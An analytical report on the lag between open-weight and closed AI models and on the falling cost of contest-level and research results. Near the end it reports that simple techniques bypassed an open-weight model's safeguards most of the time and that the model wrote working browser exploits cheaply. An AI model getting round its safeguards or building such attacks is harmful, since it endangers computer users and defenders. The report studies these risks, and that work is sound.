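A contest tests one skill on a handful of problems. To measure the lag more generally, Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, Epoch AI calculated how long open-weight models had taken to reach each score after a closed model first did. Since January 2023 the lag had averaged 3.5 months, but the estimate was rough, and its 90% confidence interval ran from 1.1 months to 5.3. Epoch AI gave the average as three months in its headline.

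The index scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI treated two models as equal if the difference between their scores was not statistically significant. For example, it counted DeepSeek-V2 as having caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, although DeepSeek-V2 scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126.

In May 2026 Epoch AI repeated the exercise with a different method. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and considered the closed model significantly better if the open-weight model came out ahead in fewer than 5% of them.

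That is a generous test, and the lag rises to six months if the open-weight model must actually have the higher score. A rough check supports the longer figure. The average gap was eight points, and Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, eight points take

8 / 14 × 12 ≈ 6.9 months

The increase from three months to four between the two analyses is weak evidence that open-weight models were falling further behind, because the analyses used different methods and four months is well within the uncertainty of the first estimate.

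Another approach sets a series of thresholds on each benchmark separately, usually five percentage points apart, and measures how long after a closed model an open-weight model crosses each one. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, crossed several thresholds that DeepSeek-R1 crossed 130 days later, on 20 January 2025. Across 17 benchmarks, this method gave a lag in 2026 of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones.

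*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate, based on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose parameters Moonshot released on 4 November 2026, had the same score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. No open-weight model had scored higher by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

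The lag of the best open-weight model grows by a day every day until a better one comes out, then drops. If a better one came out every 60 days and each was 64 days behind on release, the lag would average 64 + 30 = 94 days. Epoch AI's 2026 average includes this growth between releases, but figures taken on the day of release don't.

Estimates for particular skills tend to be longer:

- **Long tasks.** Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, using data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task a model can complete. The length that closed models can manage doubles every 5.5 months. A lag of 4.4 months therefore means that they can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long.
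- **Spatial reasoning.** Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs.
- **Computer security.** In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, was where closed models had been six to seven months earlier, according to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

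### Why the estimates disagree

Estimates of how far public models are behind can differ by a factor of three or more, even for a single model. At least three groups compared DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April 2026, with earlier closed models: yaroslavvb (2026), who used an Artificial Analysis index in *How far behind is open-source AI?*; the British institute AISI, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*; and the American institute CAISI (2026).

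| Test of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated attack on a network | None (below Claude Sonnet 4.5) | More than about 7 months |
| CAISI, combined score | – | About 8 months |

Part of the disagreement probably arises because developers can train on tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark, which raises the score more than general ability. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, and suggests their developers may tune them more aggressively to public tests. If so, indices built from public tests understate the lag.

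The lag on private tests may also look longer than it is because of how testers run the models. To keep their questions private, they often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies instead of the developer's own service. A host can set a model up badly and lower its score without anyone noticing.

The gap also depends on the length of the task. On 70 short security tasks, with five attempts at each, AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations. It also could not tell whether models got stuck because they lacked a particular security skill or could not sustain a long plan.

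Even an accurate lag can be short while the current leader is far ahead, because it measures how long ago closed models had the same ability. In June 2026 the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index. GPT-5.4 had reached that score 3.4 months earlier, but by June Claude Fable 5 scored 60, so someone choosing a model that month faced a nine-point gap. Nobody yet knew how long open-weight developers would take to close it.

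#### Models that laboratories have not released

All these indices measure the lag behind closed models that outsiders can test. Laboratories finish their models before releasing them, sometimes months before. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*. They also estimate a delay of 114 days for Claude Fable 5, assuming that Anthropic finished training the underlying model in mid-February 2026.

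These delays add to the lag. Suppose a laboratory has a model for 114 days before releasing it, and an open-weight model matches it 95 days after the release. The open-weight developer is then 209 days, or about seven months, behind the laboratory, although an index would show a lag of about three months.

Contests are useful here because laboratories rarely publish dated scores for unreleased models elsewhere. DeepSeekMath-V2 came 131 days after OpenAI's IMO gold. That gap is about the same as Epoch AI's lag behind released models, even though it includes the time OpenAI's model spent unreleased. One likely reason is that DeepSeek focused its training and a very long search on proofs alone, whereas an index measures general ability with much less computation.

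#### Tests with a maximum score

A perfect score can hide differences between models. Suppose one model solves each IMO problem with probability 97% and another with probability 99.9%. The first would solve all six problems about 83% of the time (0.97^6), and the second more than 99% of the time. In most years both would score 42 and there would appear to be no lag, even though the first model fails on a given problem 30 times as often.

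How Kimi K3 compares with closed models depends on the test. It matched their perfect scores in one test on the 2026 IMO. It also beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). On the broader index that Raschka used, it was 95 days behind when its parameters came out. On security tasks, UK AISI and CAISI found it "significantly below" the newest closed models.

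### From contests to research problems

Several models can now solve every IMO problem, so the contest is of little further use for measuring the strongest systems. Laboratories have begun to demonstrate these systems on research problems, which have no maximum score and no known solutions. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published a broad set of new mathematical results from an internal model, many with proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI wrote in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was working to release the model responsibly.

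The results did not take much computation. OpenAI estimated that the average one used about as much as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a service it already sells. That average covers only the results OpenAI published, but if it is typical, outsiders mainly lacked the model itself. At the 2025 IMO, they had mostly lacked the procedure, since better software closed most of the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's internal system.

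It will be harder to tell when public models catch up on research problems than on contest problems, because research problems have no human contestants to provide a scale and vary far more in difficulty. OpenAI has also published its proofs, so a later model's training data may include them, and checking a proof by computer doesn't show whether the model found it independently. A fair comparison would need a new set of open problems and a record of how much computation each model used on them.

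The indices miss this kind of advance almost entirely. Epoch AI, for example, scores only models with enough results on public benchmarks. As long as OpenAI kept its mathematics model internal, open-weight developers could reduce their measured lag without getting closer to matching that model.

### Will the lag shrink?

The simplest way to forecast the lag is to extend its trend. In June 2026, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, fitted a straight line to the lag on the Artificial Analysis index and found that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026. He presented the date partly as a joke. When he repeated the calculation on 18 benchmarks, the average lag was almost flat, at just under five months. On 3 December, the lag was 93 days by Raschka's measure, which uses a related index.

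According to Mozilla, the length of task that open-weight models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. But Mozilla also observes that the gap resets with every release cycle, which this estimate doesn't account for.

Cloutier and colleagues build these jumps into their forecast. They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and choose different benchmarks for each. An era begins when a closed model makes a large advance, and they measure how long open-weight models take to match it. In the reasoning era, this took 8.5 months. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months. They conclude that the time to catch up halves with each era.

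The evidence that the lag is halving is thin, because it covers only three eras and depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. On the tests used to support it, the first version of DeepSeek-R1 fell well short of o1-preview, so the reasoning era's lag of 8.5 months is measured to DeepSeek's update in May 2025. On Raschka's index, the first version was only 130 days, or 4.3 months, behind when it came out. If the reasoning era's lag was 4.3 months, the agent era's lag of 4.8 to six months is no improvement.

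Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, expects the best open-weight models to stay six to nine months behind closed ones. He advocates and builds open models, but thinks each new release leads people to exaggerate how fast they are catching up. In his view, closed models keep making new tasks possible, and open models later become able to do them too.

#### Reasons for a shorter lag

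Open-weight developers can learn from closed models through distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. Once a laboratory sells access to a model, competitors can collect the model's answers, although the laboratory's terms may forbid it. Lambert thinks distillation accounts for a large part of the catching up so far, but he expects it to matter less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning.

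According to Lambert, Chinese laboratories build openly on their competitors' work, so good methods spread quickly. American developers benefit too. NVIDIA, for example, reused DeepSeek's proof-search procedure.

Cheaper computing also helps, because a developer with a weaker model can partly compensate by generating more candidate solutions. The world's new AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

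#### Reasons for a longer one

Most of that capacity goes to the countries and companies that are already ahead. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, where the strongest open-weight models come from. Where the chips are is only a rough guide to who uses them, but the leading closed laboratories clearly have far more to spend on research and training. Lambert is surprised that this advantage hasn't produced a larger gap.

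Laboratories can also withhold their best models. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that defend computer systems, because it could build working cyberattacks on its own. About five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that an open-weight model had similarly strong abilities. The paper comes from Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, but its estimate of the gap is close to Epoch AI's six to seven months. Withholding the model gave defenders a head start but didn't prevent others from developing the same capability.

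If laboratories commonly withheld their best models, this might slow competitors more, since they can't distil a model they have no access to. But the public frontier would also advance more slowly, so open-weight models would appear to be catching up by the usual measures.

Governments could also restrict open-weight releases, which can't be withdrawn once published. In tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Officials in Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a voluntary White House framework for reviewing certain closed models doesn't cover open ones.

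In the same article, Clem Delangue, head of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, says that his company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach, and that defenders benefit widely from such tools. A critic, Papadatos, replies that attackers can change tactics within a week while a hospital cannot, and that developers should not openly release dangerous capabilities. A restriction aimed at cyberattacks could also delay open-weight models for mathematics and programming, because the leading open-weight releases, including GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, are general-purpose.

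## What a best-of-many run costs, how prices fall and who can pay

A public model can match a contest system and still cost more to run than most people can pay. Estimates for contest runs since 2025 range from 12 cents to $1.5 million, and OpenAI and Google have not published the cost of their entries. The price of a given level of ability has been falling roughly five- to tenfold a year. But getting the best available result has become more expensive over the same period, so people with small budgets get better models every year but still trail people with large budgets.

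### The runs side by side

Costs and scores in this table are for a whole contest, not a single problem.

| Run | Candidates per problem | Tokens | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaCode, Codeforces (simulated) | 100,000 or more in its main tests | Up to 77 million per 100,000 candidates | Undisclosed | Top 54% |
| o3-preview, AIMO problems, low setting | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Just under $50 | 43 of 50 |
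| o3-preview, AIMO problems, high setting | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | $8,500 to $1.5 million | 47 of 50 |
| OpenAI and Google, IMO 2025 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | 35 of 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, IMO 2025 (MathArena) | 32 | – | $108 | 13 of 42 |
| GenCluster, IOI 2025 | 5,000 per subtask | 14.6 billion | $1,700 to $11,000 | 447 of 600 |
| DeepSeekMath-V2, IMO 2025 | 64 to 8,256 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | 35 of 42 |
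| OpenAI, AtCoder 2026 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | 8,300 of 8,300 |
| NVIDIA, IOI 2026 | 1,800 | About 900 million | Undisclosed | 535 of 600 |
| NVIDIA, IMO 2026 | 384 or more | 2.31 billion | About $24,000 | 30 of 42 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, IMO 2026 (Das) | Undisclosed | – | $20 | 42 of 42 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, IMO 2026 (Cline) | Several | – | $0.12 for one run | 30 of 42 from the best marks |

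Das and MathArena reported what their runs cost. The dollar figures for GenCluster, NVIDIA and o3-preview's high setting are estimates, so they are much less certain.

Even so, the differences are large enough to remain after allowing for considerable error. Using a stronger model can save far more money than a lower price per token. GPT-5.6 Sol earned 12 more points than NVIDIA's IMO entry at about 1/1,200 of the cost, although official graders marked only NVIDIA's proofs.

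### The cost of a solved problem

The basic cost identity leaves out failed runs and the user's time. A fuller version is

cost per solved problem = (N × c + S + w × T) / P

where N is the number of candidates, c the cost of one candidate, S the cost of selection, T the hours the run takes, w what an hour of waiting costs the user, and P the chance that the selected solution is correct. Dividing by P charges the failed runs to the successful ones.

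Suppose 100 candidates cost 5 cents each, selection costs another $5, and the run finds and selects a correct solution half the time. Each run then costs $10, and each solved problem costs $20 on average, not counting time spent waiting. That is four times the cost of one run's candidates alone. This calculation assumes that the user notices a failure and tries again. A user who can't tell that a run failed will pay only once but may act on a wrong answer.

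Putting a dollar value on waiting time can change which model is cheapest. In Das's test, Kimi K3 cost $20 less than Claude Fable 5 but took 14.9 hours longer, so Fable 5 was the better choice of the two for anyone who would pay more than $1.34 to save an hour. GPT-5.6 Sol cost $31 less than Fable 5 and took 1.3 hours longer, so Fable 5 was worth the extra money only to someone who would pay about $24 or more per hour saved.

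Running candidates in parallel shortens the wait without using more tokens. This works for independent attempts, as in GenCluster, but a search that repairs its own proofs must finish one round before starting the next.

### Many cheap attempts or one expensive one

Suppose an expensive model solves a problem on 90% of its attempts and a cheap one solves it with probability p. The cheap model reaches 90% coverage after

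N = ln(1 − 0.9) / ln(1 − p)

attempts. The two options cost the same when one attempt by the expensive model costs N times as much as one by the cheap model. Checking raises that ratio. Eight checks per candidate, each at half the price of writing it, multiply the cheap model's cost by five.

| Cheap model's chance of success | Attempts for 90% coverage | Break-even price ratio | Break-even ratio with checking |
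|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| 30% | 7 | 7 | 35 |
| 10% | 22 | 22 | 110 |
| 1% | 230 | 230 | 1,150 |

At the prices in Cline's test, a run of Claude Fable 5 costs about 140 times as much as one of DeepSeek V4 Flash, and a run of GPT-5.6 Sol about 27 times as much. If V4 Flash solved a problem on 10% of attempts, 22 attempts, including checking, would cost slightly less than one by Fable 5 but about four times as much as one by Sol. V4 Flash would need to succeed on about 35% of attempts to be cheaper than Sol with checking included.

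This assumes that attempts are independent and that a checker always finds the correct one, and both assumptions favour the cheap model. Cline's results also suggest that many attempts help on only a few problems, since V4 Flash never earned more than 4 points on any of the three problems it didn't solve.

A cheaper plan is to try V4 Flash first and pay for Sol only if the checker rejects the proof. One checked attempt by V4 Flash costs about 10 cents per problem and one attempt by Sol about 54 cents. If V4 Flash succeeds half the time, the average cost is 10 + 0.5 × 54 = 37 cents, almost a third less than using Sol alone. The plan would fail if a lenient checker accepted bad proofs from V4 Flash.

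### How fast the price of a given score falls

In 2025 Epoch AI fitted a trend to the prices of successively cheaper models that later matched a leading model's benchmark score. In March 2023 GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, and cost $37.50 per million tokens. In December 2024 Phi 4, a small model, scored 53% and cost 12 cents per million tokens. On the fitted trend, the price of matching GPT-4's score fell by a factor of 40 a year.

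Across six benchmarks, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year. The fastest falls are among the least certain, because some cover only a few months. The price of GPT-4o's score on the same science questions fell from $7.50 to 12 cents between May and December 2024, and turning that into an annual rate assumes prices kept falling as fast.

Reasoning models write far more tokens, so the bill can rise even when the price per token falls. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) therefore calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark, using the lowest prices on offer between April 2024 and November 2025. They kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, then estimated how fast the cost fell at a fixed score.

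| Benchmark | Cost falls each year by a factor of | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3 | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| AIME-style problems (mathematics) | 11.7 | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7 | 0.7 to 32.2 |

The software data come from only 13 price points and are consistent with anything from a price rise (a factor below 1) to a very fast fall. When Gundlach and colleagues included models that were poor value at release, the rates dropped to 3.8, 7.0 and 1.6.

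Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) also estimates that the cost of a given level of performance falls "very roughly" 5 to 10 times a year, and warns that Epoch's earlier figures did not account for reasoning models. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score in December. Because GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, the cost of reaching that score fell only about threefold in eight months, or about 5.2 times a year.

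#### Hardware, algorithms and competition

Gundlach and colleagues used open-weight models to separate the causes of falling prices. Any hosting company can offer these models, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. The price of reaching a given score with these models fell 4.6-fold a year on the science questions and 4.7-fold on the mathematics. The researchers divided these rates by the yearly fall in hardware costs to isolate the contribution of better algorithms, which here includes better training data and distillation. They estimated the effect of competition from the difference between open-weight models and all models.

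| Yearly factor | Science | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Better algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Stronger competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| All three multiplied | 5.3 | 11.7 |

The hardware figure agrees well with Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, which puts the growth in AI chip performance per dollar at 49% a year since 2023. The competition figures are the least certain, because each is one uncertain estimate divided by another. They would also include any difference in technical progress between open and closed models. The algorithm figures apply only to the best-value models. Among all open-weight models, the price of reaching a given science score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than would be expected from cheaper hardware alone.

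#### Why some prices fall faster

On the science questions, the cost of reaching scores in the highest range fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest range. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers of stronger models gained more from distillation and from mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of a model's parameters for each token. Large, expensive models also tend to be the first to reach a new level of performance, so developers have more room to cut costs there than at low scores, which small models can already reach.

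The price of a class of models falls more slowly than the price of reaching a fixed score, because the models in each class keep improving. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that token prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones, which means they fall by factors of 1.9 and 1.6 a year. Someone who always buys the current mid-range model pays somewhat less each year for a better model.

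### GenCluster's score in three years

The table projects the price of GenCluster's IOI score, starting from about $8,800 for its run in mid-2026. The projections use the slowest rate of price decline for the science questions and both ends of the range of 5 to 10.

| Yearly fall | Mid-2027 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | $5,200 | $3,000 | $1,800 |
| 5 times | $1,800 | $350 | $70 |
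| 10 times | $880 | $88 | $9 |

After three years, the prices projected from the slow and fast rates differ about 200-fold, so the projection is only a rough guide. The faster rates also require switching to better models. Someone who repeats the run with gpt-oss-120b and the same 14.6 billion tokens benefits only from cheaper hardware, better serving software and lower profit margins. An old model's price can also rise when the cheapest host stops offering it. Gundlach and colleagues found such cases and left those increases out of their estimates.

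The true price may, however, already be lower than the starting figure. Ficek and colleagues beat GenCluster's score using less than 4% as many tokens, though with a larger model, and GPT-6 Astra has since solved the problems without a large search. The cost of solving an old contest can fall sharply once a new model can solve the problems in one attempt.

Prices may fall more slowly over the longer term. Epoch AI expects that models below some size will lack strong general abilities, however well developers distil them. Heavily distilled models also seem more brittle, so benchmark scores may overstate the ability of these cheaper models.

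### Why the best results keep getting more expensive

Gundlach and colleagues report that the cost of running whichever model holds the record on a benchmark has risen 3- to 18-fold a year. This can happen even as the price of inference, the computation for running a model, falls. If that price falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much computation, a record score costs ten times as much as before.

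Higher spending explains more of the progress on some tests than on others. When Gundlach and colleagues held cost fixed, progress was only about half as fast on the science questions, but the rate barely changed on the mathematics and software tests. They suggest that reinforcement learning improved mathematics and software performance without directly raising the cost of running the models.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, asks whether agents are becoming more expensive relative to people. He uses a chart from METR that plots the length of task each model can complete against the cost of running it. Task length is the time a human expert needs, and a model's horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Dividing the cost by the horizon gives an hourly rate that can be compared with a software engineer's $120.

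The models' lowest hourly costs ranged from 40 cents for Grok 4 to $40 for o3. Costs rose steeply near each model's limit. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of 1.5 hours. Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour.

Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, but it is probably weaker than that, because the chart covers few models and METR had estimated the prices for o3 and GPT-5, the most expensive ones, from o1's. The method may also exaggerate hourly costs. A budget has to cover the longest tasks a model completes, so dividing it by the length of a middling task can give a much higher figure than the model usually spends per hour.

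Ord has also argued that reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to improve models unless the models also run for longer. Epoch AI summarises his case, which rests on two charts from OpenAI's launch of o1. Using 100 times as much inference raised the score on a mathematics exam from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the gain from inference would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Unlike training, which a developer pays for once, inference has to be paid for on every task.

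Epoch AI agrees that more inference is often the cheaper way to solve a problem that a model can already solve. It doubts the figure of 10,000, because the charts have few points and no numbers on their horizontal axes, and because training methods have since improved. It also thinks the high cost is temporary. If a task first costs $50,000 and prices fall tenfold a year, it costs $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. But people who can't wait for the newest ability still have to pay the launch price.

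Contests fit this pattern only in part. Once GPT-5.6 Sol could earn all 42 points at the IMO for $20, spending more could not raise the score. Research has no such limit. OpenAI's agents used 300 billion tokens on a set of mathematical problems in 2026, about 20 times as many as GenCluster used on its whole contest.

### Wider access, longer lead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how an ability can spread while the leaders stay ahead. Their model concerns the cost of training. Hardware turns an investment of i dollars into computation, at a rate f_h, and algorithms turn that computation into performance, at a rate f_a:

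performance = f_a(f_h(i))

As hardware and algorithms improve, reaching a given level of performance costs less, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. For example, training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The same investment also buys better performance, which they call the performance effect. The largest investors benefit from this too, so they keep reaching new abilities first. These investors have also raised their spending faster than others and can keep some of their best methods secret.

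The same reasoning applies to running a model. If prices fall tenfold a year, a user with $10 per problem will be able to buy today's $10,000 result in three years. By then, a user with $10,000 per problem will be able to buy what would now cost $10 million. If prices fall fivefold a year instead, the user with $10 will wait about 4.3 years for today's $10,000 result.

The access effect is clear in the contests. In July 2025 only OpenAI and Google had a model known to reach 35 points at the IMO under contest conditions, and a year later anyone could buy a perfect score for $20. The leaders' continued advantage is clear in OpenAI's research mathematics, which no public model is known to have matched. The IMO results also fit Pilz and colleagues' prediction that when a task has a maximum useful performance, leaders gain little from further efficiency and others catch up.

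The GenCluster team used a model that OpenAI had released, and NVIDIA's small Nemotron-Cascade 2 was trained partly on proofs from a much larger open-weight model. This differs from the core of Pilz and colleagues' model, in which smaller developers can eventually afford to train an equivalent system themselves. Pilz and colleagues treat the use of released models as an additional factor. Contest abilities therefore spread faster than falling training costs alone would have allowed, but how fast depended on what the large developers chose to sell or release.

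The leaders' advantage sometimes comes from a large investment in training rather than from spending more on each problem. For example, a ChatGPT Pro subscriber could afford the computation behind OpenAI's average published mathematical result but didn't have access to the model.

### Who can run what

| User | What they can run | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriber | A finished product, such as Deep Think | The provider sets the procedure and the usage limits |
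| Buyer of tokens | Any model sold by the token, in any harness | The provider can change or withdraw a closed model |
| Owner of two linked desktop machines | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Too slow for thousands of candidates |
| University with one eight-chip server | Two copies of V4 Flash, or GenCluster in about four days | Most such servers can't hold Kimi K3 |
| Large company | Kimi K3, and searches across hundreds of chips | No access to other companies' internal models |

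For most people, buying tokens is the cheapest way to get a high score. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Flash* describes the hardware needed to run the model without a host (vLLM is a program that many hosts use to run models). V4 Flash uses 13 billion parameters for each token, which largely determines how much computation the token takes, but the machine has to hold all 284 billion in memory. They take up about 160 gigabytes, mostly because DeepSeek stores them at four bits each.

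An eight-chip H100 server has 640 gigabytes of memory, so four of its chips can hold one copy of the model. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash* also uses four chips, but of the company's newer B200 type. One DGX Spark, a desktop machine with 128 gigabytes, is too small, but two linked together are enough.

Running a model takes more memory than its parameters alone occupy. In one test that vLLM reports, a single AMD chip with 256 gigabytes of memory ran V4 Flash but had room for only about 4,000 tokens of text at a time. The model's highest reasoning setting needs room for 384,000.

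Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost ten times as many as V4 Flash. If they take up the same space on average, the model would need about 1,600 gigabytes. Holding that much takes at least 20 H100s before any working memory, which means three eight-chip servers. A single server with eight of AMD's 288-gigabyte chips could also hold it. The cloud company Hyperstack similarly says that DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, needs more than one H100 server.

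A university with one server can also use fewer chips and wait longer. GenCluster would take about 820 hours on one B200, or just over four days on eight. NVIDIA's search at the 2026 IMO used 4,800 processor-hours, which would take eight similar chips 25 days. The university could repeat that search, but not fast enough to have entered the contest.

Owning or renting chips to run a model rarely saves money at a small scale. *DeepSeek V4*, an anonymous guide to running the model of that name, lists a price of $0.28 per million output tokens. Four H100s at an illustrative rent of $3 an hour each cost about $8,800 a month, enough to buy 31 billion output tokens at that price. The chips would have to produce nearly 12,000 tokens a second all month to break even. People have other reasons to run their own copy, such as working without an internet connection or training the model further.

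In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card trailed the best models by a year or less. Cline predicts that models on phones will solve the 2027 IMO problems. A phone probably couldn't do this by choosing the best of many solutions. Nemotron-Cascade 2 has only 30 billion parameters, which would take up about 17 gigabytes at V4 Flash's average storage per parameter, but its full search makes up to 74,880 calls per problem. Assuming, for illustration, 10,000 tokens per call and 20 tokens a second, a search of that length would take more than a year. A phone model would need to solve most problems within a few attempts.

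AI companies have much larger budgets. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, the company's median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at public prices, and the heaviest tenth more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that is more than $150,000 and $1.75 million per person, though OpenAI's own costs are probably lower than its public prices. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that this use was recently doubling about every month.

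### Benefits and misuse of cheaper capability

Lower prices let more people use and check strong models. Gundlach and colleagues note that evaluating one model on some benchmarks already costs thousands of dollars, which shuts out small academic groups. They warn that if the best results keep getting more expensive, only people and organisations with large budgets may have access to them. They want evaluators to publish costs alongside scores. If costs had been published with the IMO results, readers could have told how much of a gold medal came from the model and how much from spending.

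Cheap access also helps attackers. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. The developers had published the fixes, but users had not yet received them. Best-of-many selection suits attack programs as well as contest programs because an attacker can run each candidate and keep one that works. If the cost fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, each attack would cost $100 to $200 by October 2027.

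Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous abilities to appear first in models from the largest investors and spread later. They recommend using that time to test for such abilities, share the findings with governments and build defences. These investors' stronger models can help, for example by finding security flaws before weaker models can exploit them.

This strategy depends on defenders keeping up with attackers. Pilz and colleagues fear that attackers may have a lasting advantage in fields such as biotechnology, even against defenders with better models. They think governments should watch for AI abilities that could give attackers such an advantage, and prepare ways to restrict their spread before falling costs make them available to more people.
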